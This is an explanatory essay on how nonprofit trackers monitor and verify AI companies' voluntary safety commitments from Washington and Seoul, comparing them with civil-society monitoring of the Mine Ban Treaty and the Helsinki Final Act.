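# Civil society trackers as verifiers of voluntary AI safety commitments

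## What would it mean to verify a voluntary AI safety commitment?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to test, secure and report on their systems in ways that no law required when they made them. Governments brokered the two best-known sets. The White House secured eight commitments in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set created a body to inspect the companies, so nonprofits, university researchers and campaigners have set up trackers, which are non-governmental projects that regularly record and publish whether named companies keep stated promises. Whether a tracker can verify anything, in the sense used in arms control or accounting, depends on exactly what the companies promised and what counts as checking it.

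### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They undertook to:

1. put their models through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), with outside experts as well as their own staff;
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
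3. protect unreleased model weights, the files that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. help users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are fit for;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

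Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented the promises as a bridge to government action. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

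The September signatories agreed to a slightly different text from the July one. In July, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. It also added qualifiers. Companies would look for particular dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would share information only as privacy law and their contracts allowed. These differences matter for verification. If a company releases a model that beats its own last model but trails its rivals', it has committed to publish a safety report under the September wording, but arguably not under the July wording.

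The commitments require little public reporting. Under commitment 6, companies publish a report on each significant new model in scope, covering its safety evaluations, its main limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Under commitment 1, they also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. Most of the other commitments don't require companies to tell the public what they did. Nobody created a mechanism to monitor the promises, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which university researchers tried to score all 16 signatories on public evidence. The White House conceded in its preface to the July text that managing the risks would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", and the companies meant their promises to last only until regulation on substantially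 the same issues arrived. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on the commitments, but left the commitments in place.

### The Seoul commitments

The second set included companies from more countries. The UK government's 21 May 2024 press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories. Ten are North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI brought the number to 20 in February 2025.

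AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies manage risk effectively. They promise to assess risks across a model's life (paragraph I), set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable (II), explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III), and set out what they will do if a model reaches one (IV). In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy the model at all. They also promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). The second outcome is accountability, and its single paragraph (VI) commits companies to adhere to the first five and to assign people and resources to the job. The third outcome is transparency towards outsiders (VII and VIII).

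The only promise with a deadline was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

In Washington the companies agreed to a common list of commitments, but in Seoul they promised to write their own and choose their own thresholds, so a tracker faces up to 20 different standards. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

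Under paragraph VII, companies report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The text names no one outside the company to decide when the exception applies. Companies should still share more detailed information with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders, including civil society, take part in assessing their risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. A company could comply by explaining that no outsiders take part. The commitments provide for no monitoring body and no penalties. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in the British press release, but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".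 California and the European Union have since given some of these promises legal force.

### Monitoring, evaluation, verification and enforcement

Arms control has an established vocabulary for verification. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), divides verification into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the information technically, and judging whether a party complies. The judgement is often partly political, even when the data are objective.

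Monitoring, verification, evaluation and enforcement are different activities. Monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of information about whether a party is keeping a commitment. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (2012), an article on rebel groups and the laws of war, defines it almost identically. Verification is establishing whether the party has kept the commitment, from evidence that does not rest only on its own word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification more loosely, as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The definition here adds the requirement about evidence because without it a company's statement that it had kept its promise might count as confirmation. Evaluation, as *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term, covers any activity that measures or analyses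 the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them, whether or not anyone has made a commitment. Enforcement is imposing a consequence for a breach.

The White House signatories, for example, promised to protect model weights by restricting access to staff whose jobs require it, running a robust programme for detecting insider threats, and keeping the weights in an appropriately secure environment. To monitor this promise, a tracker reads each company's security pages and its system cards (the documents that companies publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards) and records what they disclose and when it changes. An evaluator might hire a team to try to steal the weights and see how far it gets. Verifying the promise requires comparing the list of people who can open the files with the list of people who need to, which takes access logs and probably interviews.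 Enforcement would be a fine or a lost contract for a company that had left the files open. A company could pass verification but fail the evaluation, because a skilled attacker might steal the weights even if the company had restricted access exactly as it promised.

Outsiders can monitor a promise to secure model weights but can hardly verify it. Wang and colleagues found no qualifying public evidence on weight security for 11 of the 16 companies. They do not call this non-disclosure a breach, because a company may have kept its promise but withheld details that would help a thief.

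*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information a reviewer could use into four kinds: structural (how a company intends to govern itself), procedural (how it puts its policies into effect), operational (how the procedures work in practice) and technical (the models and infrastructure themselves). For the security of model weights, these might be, respectively, the published security policy, internal records of access decisions, interviews with engineers, and the access-control system. A tracker that works from public documents sees mostly structural information.

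Verification in arms control also depends on consent, which AI trackers do not have. The UN Disarmament Commission drew up 16 principles of verification in 1988. Under one of them, verification is conducted by the parties to an agreement, or by an organisation acting at their request and with their explicit consent. None of the signatories in Washington or Seoul agreed to inspection by a nonprofit. UNIDIR holds that citizen monitors working from open sources can fill gaps but cannot replace formal verification.

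On that strict view, most of what trackers do is monitoring plus a judgement. But the view is too strict for some promises. If a company has promised to publish something, the publication is the evidence, and anyone with a web browser can verify that the promise was kept.

### Published, adequate, followed

The Seoul frameworks raise three separate questions about each company: whether it published the document it promised, whether the document is any good, and whether the company follows it.

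Even the yes-or-no question of whether companies published their safety frameworks requires somebody to decide which companies and which documents count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, counts 12 companies that published a framework and names six signatories that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics also signed but appear on neither list.

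*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) judges a framework's adequacy by whether it would keep risks to an acceptable level if the company adhered to it. The rubric treats adherence as a separate category and adds a third, assurance, for whether outsiders can confirm either. Stelling and colleagues grade the frameworks' texts against 65 criteria, but they acknowledge that they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. So a company can earn marks for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

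Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review. Grading the framework's text cannot establish compliance. Stelling and colleagues note that such grades may underrate a company with strong practices but little documentation, and overrate one with detailed promises but poor follow-through. They write that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing.

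If an assessment merges how strong a commitment is with whether the company kept it, a reader may mistake a low grade for evidence of a broken promise when the company has fully kept a weak one, or mistake a well-written framework for evidence of safe conduct. The two questions do affect each other, though. If a company writes only that it "may consider" a pause in development, nothing it does could contradict that statement, so a compliance review could not find a violation.

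### The steps of a check

A complete check runs from the wording of a promise to somebody's reaction to the result.

| Step | What happens | Example: access to model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The checker fixes the wording, the version and the signatory | Commitment 3, July or September 2023 text |
| Indicator | The checker turns the promise into a specific, scorable question | Does the company limit access to relevant staff? |
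| Evidence | The checker gathers documents, test results or testimony | Security policies and system cards; with inside access, logs and interviews |
| Judgement | The checker decides whether the evidence answers the question | Is one sentence about "access controls" enough? |
| Reply | The company comments on the draft finding | The company points to a page that the checker missed |
| Publication | The checker releases the result and the reasons | A score with a quotation and its source |
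| Consequence | Somebody acts on the result | A customer, an investor or a regulator asks questions |

The checker uses its own judgement most when turning a promise into indicators. Wang and colleagues observe that the White House text has no criteria that would settle whether a company has done enough, so they had to supply their own. They split the commitment on model weights into three indicators, covering cybersecurity practices, an insider threat programme and limits on access. Another team could have divided it differently. At the far end of the table, the tracker has little control. It can name and shame a company by publicising a breach, so that damage to the company's reputation puts pressure on it, but that pressure has to come from others.

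### Four tests of a credible check

A checker with no power to inspect or punish depends on being believed. Four tests help to decide whether it should be.

The first test is whether the checker stated its standard in advance. Otherwise it can fit the standard, knowingly or not, to the companies it already admires or distrusts. Wang and colleagues pass only in part, because they took their indicators from the commitments' own wording but worked out what would satisfy each one during scoring, when they disagreed. That is defensible with a text this vague, but it means they developed the standard and the results together. Even a clear standard set in advance can differ from what companies promised. Stelling and colleagues derive their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which they describe as an aspirational benchmark. A low score against that benchmark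 does not prove that a company broke its commitment.

Others must also be able to inspect the evidence. Stelling and colleagues publish the score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of their 780 pairings of company and criterion, so readers can identify exactly where they disagree. But the most telling evidence is often confidential. Brundage and colleagues propose auditors who would see non-public information and publish summaries or redacted reports. These auditors could learn far more than a tracker can, but the public would have to take more of their findings on trust.

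A right of reply guards against simple mistakes, which are likely when the evidence is scattered. Wang and colleagues complain that companies take documents down or bury them several layers deep on their websites. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. A reply is still the company's own account, so it needs checking. This applies to the answers that, according to Wang and colleagues, six of the seven original White House signatories gave when *MIT Technology Review* asked how they had met their commitments.

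Finally, the judge should have no stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors. The same concern applies to their own proposal, since some of its many authors work at organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that could carry out such reviews. Trackers can have a stake too. SaferAI helped to write G42's safety framework and then placed it third of the 12 it graded. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. Disclosure does not remove the stake, but they also publish their reasoning, so a sceptical reader can check each of G42's marks.

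## How did campaigners come to monitor the ban on landmines?

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Convention, forbids its member states to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear their mined land. These obligations are legally binding, unlike the AI commitments made in Washington and Seoul. But the treaty has no inspectorate, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of nonprofits, has monitored compliance since 1999, though it has no power to conduct inspections. Its annual report, the *Landmine Monitor*, names the states that it believes have violated the treaty.

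### Why the treaty has no inspectors

Trevor Findlay (1999), then director of VERTIC, a London research centre on verification, explains the omission in *Verification of the Ottawa Convention*. The states that wanted a ban disagreed about how to police it. Germany wanted the checks that are standard in arms control, Canada wanted something milder, and Mexico wanted none. Most of the African participants sympathised with Mexico's view. Many campaigners were also ready to give up strict verification, because they wanted a treaty quickly and suspected governments of using the subject to delay one. There were some grounds for this suspicion. States such as Australia, Russia and the United States, which preferred to negotiate in the UN's Conference on Disarmament, where decisions require consensus, were among the most doubtful that a ban could be verified.

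Austria's first draft, in February 1997, had no provisions on verification. After other governments complained, a second draft allowed any member to request a "challenge inspection" of another, and gave a board of experts 24 hours to decide on the request. Some governments found this too intrusive. In the third draft, the inspection became a "fact-finding mission", and a meeting of the members would decide on requests instead of the experts.

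Money was also a concern, because governments were already paying for new inspectorates for chemical weapons and nuclear tests. The Norwegian diplomat Steffen Kongstad (1999) recalls in *The Continuation of the Ottawa Process* that countries with minefields did not want a secretariat to use up funds that could pay for clearing mines. The negotiators also thought weak checks would be acceptable. A state that secretly kept nuclear weapons could threaten its neighbours' existence, but one that hid landmines, which most governments regard as defensive, would gain little advantage.

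### What the treaty provides instead

Under Article 7, each member reports to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of joining and updates the report by 30 April every year. The report covers the number and types of mines in stock, the location of mined areas, the mines kept for training, and progress in destroying stocks and closing factories. UN staff compile and circulate the reports, but no official body is responsible for checking them on the ground.

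Article 8 lets one member challenge another. The accuser sends a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to reply. If the reply is late or unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the next annual meeting or propose a special one, which goes ahead if a third of the members agree within 14 days. If a simple majority of those voting agree, the meeting can send up to nine experts into the country for up to 14 days, on at least 72 hours' notice. Findlay found nothing that lets the accused state refuse them. After the experts report, the members can ask the state to correct the problem, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.

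These powers are fairly strong on paper, but only a state can invoke them, and doing so is close to a public accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate that makes routine visits, so an inspection need not imply suspicion. Under the Mine Ban Treaty a mission is a last resort, and Findlay thought this made members less likely ever to send one. He also pointed out that calling a special meeting could take four weeks, long enough to remove or hide the evidence.

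In May 2013, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, Human Rights Watch (2013), a founding member of the ICBL, noted that no state had formally invoked Article 8. Thailand did so on 24 July 2025, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused Cambodia of breaking the ban and asked the Secretary-General to obtain clarification. Mines had injured people along the two countries' contested border. Cambodia says the mines were old, while Thailand's foreign minister complains that Cambodia has not addressed the specific incidents, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines*. At the annual meeting in December 2025, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for the Secretary-General's help in setting up an independent fact-finding mission. Cambodia was at the time one of the four members of the treaty's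 Committee on Cooperative Compliance, which takes up alleged violations with the states concerned, according to the Twenty-Second Meeting of the States Parties' *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025).

### How the Landmine Monitor works

The ICBL created the Monitor in June 1998. That September, 150 campaigners met in Dublin to study how others monitored promises, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the Northern Ireland peace accord. Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham (1999), who worked on the project at Human Rights Watch, recount in *Landmine Monitor: Citizens Verification in Action* that the campaigners found no single model to copy. They settled on a network of researchers, a central database and an annual report. The ICBL released the first report on 3 May 1999 in Maputo, Mozambique, at the first meeting of the treaty's members.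 It ran to 1,100 pages and had an entry for every country, whether or not it had signed the treaty.

Each edition of the Landmine Monitor begins with researchers gathering public information, many of them in the countries where they live. More than 80 researchers covered over 100 countries for the first report, and Carnegie Endowment (2000) counted 115 organisations and individuals in 95 countries for the second. The network is much smaller now. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) credits "more than a dozen" researchers with country-specific contributions on more than 30 countries, and a central editorial team of twelve does the rest of the work. The Monitor occasionally sends out field missions, but it keeps its researchers away from active war zones, where much of the mine-laying happens.

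The editors then compare their findings with the states' own Article 7 reports. The Yemen profile in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* shows how detailed this checking can be. (The project took the longer name when it began to cover cluster bombs too.) Yemen declared 3,760 mines kept for training in most years from 2008 but 4,000 in 2011, and the editors record that it never explained the difference. They also record that Yemen has never reported what it uses these mines for, although members agreed in 2004 to do so.

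A committee of five nonprofits reviews the text with ICBL staff and the leaders of the editorial team, so the review is largely internal. The ICBL publishes the report shortly before or at the members' annual meeting and invites governments to send comments and corrections. Some governments object. After the first edition listed Senegal and Turkey among the governments that had used mines in 1998 or early 1999, both denied it. In that edition, *Landmine Monitor Report* also printed contributions from Austria and others in appendices, with a notice that neither side necessarily endorsed what the other had written.

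The wording of the findings varies with the evidence. In the 2025 edition, the editors write that Russia and Myanmar, which are not members, "used" mines extensively. For Ukraine, a member, they report "increasing indications" of use on an unclear scale. For Cambodia, they report an accusation and a denial. The list of states that develop, produce or acquire mines has twelve entries, but only four of those states seem to be actively producing or developing them. The other eight are listed because they have not promised never to do so. The editors say this plainly, but a reader who skips the explanation could mistake all twelve for active producers.

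Goose and Wareham described the Monitor as an effort by civil society to hold governments to account with public information. They wrote that it was "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime", and the ICBL repeats the sentence almost unchanged in 2025. Others have claimed more. Marian Hobbs, a former disarmament minister of New Zealand, said in 2005 that nonprofits provided the treaty's "official verification", according to Scoop's *Landmine Monitor supports disarmament treaty*. The founders' description is more accurate, because most of the Monitor's work is monitoring and amounts to verification only where someone finds a witness or digs up a mine.

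Governments pay for a good part of the Monitor's work. The 2025 edition lists as donors the Holy See, the governments of Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland and the United States, and private donors. All of these governments except the United States are members of the treaty, so the Monitor reports on the conduct of its own funders. The American money is restricted to research on subjects such as contamination, casualties and clearance, and the list of subjects does not include the use, production or transfer of mines. Whoever asked for this restriction, it did not stop the Monitor from criticising the United States. The same edition reports that the United States announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

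### Findlay's assessment

Findlay judged how far anybody could verify the ban by following a mine from the laboratory to the field.

| Stage | How far outsiders could detect a breach, according to Findlay |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Satellites and aircraft can watch outdoor test sites, but not work inside laboratories |
| Production | Hard to detect, because factories can be small and have no distinctive features; home-made production is nearly impossible to find |
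| Stockpiling | Observers can easily watch a state destroy the mines it has declared, but cannot prove that it declared them all |
| Transfer | Customs officers will catch some shipments, probably no larger a share than they do of illegal drugs |
| Training | Manuals, doctrine and training grounds are difficult to conceal, even in closed societies |
| Use | Relatively easy to establish, but often only after a mine has hurt someone |

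The ban is therefore easiest to check at the stage that does the harm. Findlay considered this fortunate for the campaigners and thought landmines were much better suited to monitoring by nonprofits than chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The treaty's simplicity also helps, because it bans nearly all antipersonnel mines. A single newly planted mine is a violation, so nobody has to count how many a state has laid. The exception for training weakens this advantage, because the treaty doesn't specify how many mines a state may keep. Findlay compared the exception to the provision for scientific whaling.

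He called the Monitor's first collection of data impressive, and thought one advantage of its unofficial status was that it could publicise allegations that an official body would find awkward to raise. But he did not think it could replace an inspectorate. He recommended a modest secretariat and routine visits to declared stockpiles, voluntary at first. His sharpest criticism was that a select group of Western member states paid for the Monitor, and one of them might some day break the treaty. He wanted an independent trust fund to support it. The treaty now has a small secretariat, but the Monitor's 2025 donor list suggests that it still depends on governments in much the way that worried him.

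### Yemen's mines at Bani Jarmooz

The first confirmed use of antipersonnel mines by a member state's armed forces was in Yemen in 2011, during the uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh. That July, the Republican Guard set up camps at Bani Jarmooz, a farming district north of the capital, Sanaa. A villager later told Human Rights Watch that in late September or early October he had watched through binoculars as 10 to 15 soldiers in Republican Guard uniforms laid mines in a dry river bed where local children played. In November several people stepped on mines there, including rescuers who had gone in to help the wounded.

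The evidence reached the public about eighteen months later. In April 2013 a local nonprofit, Yemen Rights, reported that the commander of one of the camps had told a truce meeting that his men had planted 8,000 mines. Nine days later, Human Rights Watch visited Bani Jarmooz with Yemen Rights. It interviewed victims, identified a Soviet-made mine from residents' descriptions and drawings, and recognised two other types in a journalist's photographs. All the casualties had occurred near the camps, and the investigators knew of no other military activity that could account for the mines. Human Rights Watch published its findings on 27 May, just before a week-long meeting of the treaty's members. By then the mines had killed or injured at least 15 civilians, nine of them children.

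Nobody could have gathered this kind of evidence by reading official reports. Each part has weaknesses, since the commander's admission was second-hand and the villagers had been in conflict with the soldiers, but the accounts came from several people and agreed with one another.

Yemen's government responded to the allegation in *Yemen Response to AP Mines use in Yemen during 2011*, which acknowledged a letter from the ICBL and promised an official investigation. In November 2013 the prime minister's office admitted that a "violation" of the treaty had occurred. As the annual meeting opened, Human Rights Watch (2013) described this as the first such admission by any member. The admission was probably easier for this government than it would have been for its predecessor, because Saleh had left office and his successor was breaking up the Republican Guard.

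The remedies did not follow. In March 2014 Yemen sent the members an interim report with plans to clear and mark the area. Human Rights Watch (2014) found the next month that nobody had cleared or fenced anything or been held responsible for the mines, which had injured or killed at least seven more civilians in the past year. In June Yemen told the members that a military prosecutor had opened an investigation. Houthi rebels seized Bani Jarmooz at about the same time. In October 2016 the Committee on Cooperative Compliance thanked Yemen for its willingness to talk and said it would welcome an update. The campaigners had established the breach and obtained an admission within seven months of publishing, but neither they nor the other members could get the mines cleared.

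### Thirty thousand mines in a warehouse

Nobody had noticed an earlier breach in Yemen. In April 2002 the country reported that it had finished destroying its stockpile, almost a year ahead of its deadline. But in November 2006 another 30,000 antipersonnel mines turned up in an old military warehouse that was being converted into a tourist site. Yemen declared the mines and destroyed them in December 2007.

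Yemen had therefore held a large illegal stockpile for more than three years after the deadline, while its official report said it had none. It may simply have forgotten the mines. Either way, the Monitor could not have known about them, because it works from public information and there was none about mines in a locked warehouse. Its editors noticed that Yemen's figures did not quite add up (Yemen cited both 74,000 and 78,000 mines destroyed), but they could not have found uncounted mines by comparing those figures.

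The mines at Bani Jarmooz raised the same doubt. Some were Hungarian GYATA-64s, a type Yemen had never declared. Human Rights Watch concluded that either the 2002 declaration was wrong or Yemen had since acquired new mines, which would also have broken the treaty. It asked the government which was true. The Monitor's later profile of Yemen still gives both possibilities.

### States that leave openly

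Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited the threat from Russia, which has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022 and has never joined the treaty.

A state can lawfully leave the treaty by giving notice and waiting until the withdrawal takes legal effect. Monitors are not needed to detect a withdrawal and cannot prevent one. The departures might even count slightly in the treaty's favour, because governments that expected to ignore it could have stayed in and kept quiet. But they also show a limit of naming and shaming, which works on governments that want to be thought law-abiding. These governments found a lawful way to get the weapons back. In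 a statement from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), Mark Hiznay, the Monitor's editor for ban policy, could only object that five states had renounced their obligations "in a matter of months", when clearing mines can take decades.

Ukraine's case is harder to classify because it is neither an honest exit nor a concealed breach. Ukraine remains a member but announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation during the war, which the ICBL considers unlawful. Citing social media posts, the Monitor reports signs that Ukrainian companies and individuals are making antipersonnel mines. In such a case, a tracker has to decide whether to judge a party by the promise it made or by the one it now says it is keeping.

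Casualty figures alone do not show how well the treaty is working. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025. The Monitor counted at least 6,279 in 2024, including victims of other leftover explosives. But almost half of the 2024 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty, so the total can rise because of wars in countries that the treaty does not bind.

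### Armed groups that agree to inspection

Only states can join the treaty, but rebel and militant groups laid antipersonnel mines in ten member states during the period covered by the 2025 *Landmine Monitor*. Geneva Call, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2000, lets such groups commit to the ban themselves by signing its Deed of Commitment. The deed is closer to the AI pledges than the treaty is, because signing is voluntary, the signers are not states, and a nonprofit checks compliance.

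The group renounces antipersonnel mines under any circumstances, including home-made devices that a victim sets off. It promises to order its commanders to comply, discipline fighters who disobey, and cooperate in clearing mines and helping victims. It also agrees in writing to let Geneva Call and its partner organisations monitor and verify the commitment, including through visits and inspections wherever there may be mines. It accepts that Geneva Call may publicise whether it complies.

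Dozens of groups have signed, and by Geneva Call's account most have kept to the ban. That judgement deserves some caution, because the organisation needs to stay on speaking terms with the groups it judges. But it does investigate. In 2009 it sent a verification mission to the southern Philippines after the army accused the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a signatory, of using mines. The Front had agreed to such visits when it signed the Deed. At that time, no state had requested a clarification or sent a mission under Article 8.

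### What carries over to AI companies

A mine stays where a soldier put it, and its design helps to show where it came from. An AI company that skips a promised test leaves no comparable evidence for outsiders to find. But the stages in Findlay's assessment suggest that some AI promises are easier to check than others. A promise to publish a document resembles the ban on using mines, since the result is in the open. A promise to restrict access to model weights, or to test models internally before release, is more like the ban on stockpiling, because outsiders will probably discover a false declaration only by luck or from an insider.

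The witnesses differ too. The villagers of Bani Jarmooz were the victims of the breach and did not work for the Republican Guard. An AI company's employees are the people best placed to see it break a promise about its internal conduct, but they depend on it for their pay and may owe it confidentiality. Users can report how a released model behaves, but not what the company knew when it released the model.

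Campaigners against landmines also had a rule that most people could apply, but they have spent years arguing about borderline cases. The ICBL holds that the treaty covers anti-vehicle mines that a person could set off by an innocent act, and that members should not let American mines pass through their territory. Goose and Wareham describe governments that were unclear on the first point or disagreed on the second. Most of the text of AI commitments is open to this kind of dispute, so a tracker usually has to defend its interpretation of a promise before it can say that anyone broke it.

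System cards and safety frameworks give a tracker something to check, as Article 7 reports do, but they are less useful. Treaty members answer a fixed list of questions every year and send the answers to one place, which is how the Monitor's editors could notice 240 extra mines in Yemen's figures for 2011. AI companies decide much of what to report and in what form. A common format would let trackers find similar contradictions without requiring companies to give them access. It also helps to have a false statement on the record. The warehouse find proved a breach only because there was a deadline, and it was embarrassing because Yemen had told the UN that it had met the deadline.

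Human Rights Watch timed its evidence on Yemen for a meeting between Yemen's diplomats and other members of the treaty, who then pressed for an investigation and received an interim report. The most obvious thing AI trackers lack is such a meeting. The signatories in Seoul did not agree to a time when they must answer a tracker's findings, and they did not promise to question one another. Trackers can publish just before an AI summit, but a company that says nothing in response breaks no commitment.

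The treaty's negotiators tolerated weak verification partly because a hidden stock of mines would bring little military advantage. An AI company that quietly shortens its safety testing may release a model before its rivals do, and if the model is dangerous, the harm could spread far beyond the company's customers. The landmine record therefore comes from a setting where monitoring was easier and secret violations mattered less. Of the practices in that record, an AI company could most readily adopt Geneva Call's inspection clause, since it can consent to a visit by a nonprofit without waiting for a treaty or for its competitors.

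## What do human rights monitors show about promises that nobody enforces?

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a closer precedent for the AI commitments than the Mine Ban Treaty. Thirty-five governments signed it to ease the Cold War in Europe. They describe its commitments as "politically binding" rather than legally binding, according to CER's *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (2025). Finland, which kept the original, told the United Nations that the text, unlike a treaty, was not eligible for registration.

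The Soviet Union wanted *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe because it declared Europe's frontiers inviolable. In return, the Soviets accepted Principle VII, which committed every signatory to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief. Soviet officials could answer complaints by citing Principle VI, which forbade intervention in other states' internal affairs. Ronald Reagan, not yet president, thought the West had put a "stamp of approval" on Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. CEPA (2025) summarizes the critics' view that the West got "unenforceable promises on human rights" in exchange.

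Three less conspicuous provisions proved important. The signatories agreed to publish the text in their own countries, which gave citizens a standard to judge their governments by. They also agreed to meet again in 1977 to review progress, which gave citizens a date to prepare for. Finally, they confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights", which citizens could cite to argue that they were allowed to check on their government.

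### The Moscow Helsinki Group

Soviet newspapers printed the Final Act in full. Badalassi and Snyder, in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, credit this with spurring unofficial activity across the Soviet bloc. On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov announced that he and ten others had formed a group to promote the agreement's fulfilment in the USSR. According to the US government's Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, ordinary people heard about the group on foreign radio and began sending it complaints. They wrote about labour camps, psychiatric hospitals, the treatment of religious and ethnic minorities, and refusals to let people emigrate.

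The group checked the complaints where it could. A typical report described a case, identified the provisions of the Final Act and of Soviet law that the authorities had broken, and called on the other signatories to act. Members sent copies by registered post to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and to the Moscow embassies of the 34 other signatories. They also gave the reports to foreign journalists. The group compiled 195 reports in six years. The American commission published translations. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia.

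The KGB, the Soviet security service, declared the Moscow group illegal within three days. In 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Another founder, Anatoly Shcharansky, received thirteen years in prison and camps. By the end of 1981 only three members in the country were still free. One of them, Sofia Kalistratova, was in her seventies and soon faced charges. The group disbanded in September 1982. Its members could document the abuses because they were close to them, which also put them within reach of the police.

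### Helsinki Watch and the review conferences

Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, began in New York in 1978 to support these groups. *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) traces the idea to Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador at the first review conference, who helped secure $400,000 from the Ford Foundation for two years' work. The founders planned to report on the United States as well as the Soviet bloc because they thought their credibility abroad depended on it.

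At first the staff in New York mostly collected documents that monitoring groups had sent out of Eastern Europe and testimony from recent emigrants. In 1981 they decided to do more of their own research. That autumn the executive director, Jeri Laber, travelled alone through Czechoslovakia, Poland, Hungary and Yugoslavia. On such trips she gave her occupation as "housewife" and kept her notes rolled up in her coat pockets in case somebody searched her luggage. She also had to consider how publicity might harm her sources. When Hungarian dissidents proposed a Helsinki group of their own, she discouraged them from founding it formally because she feared what would happen to them.

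Governments heard all this material at the review conferences, held in Belgrade in 1977–78, in Madrid from 1980 to 1983 and in Vienna from 1986 to 1989. Western diplomats had previously raised individual cases in confidence, but the Carter administration began to name them publicly at Belgrade. Helsinki Watch kept a representative in Madrid long after most journalists and other nonprofits had left. When Laber arrived there from her 1981 journey, the American ambassador gave a lunch at which she briefed 14 ambassadors from NATO and neutral states. She had the impression that many of them were thinking about individual victims for the first time.

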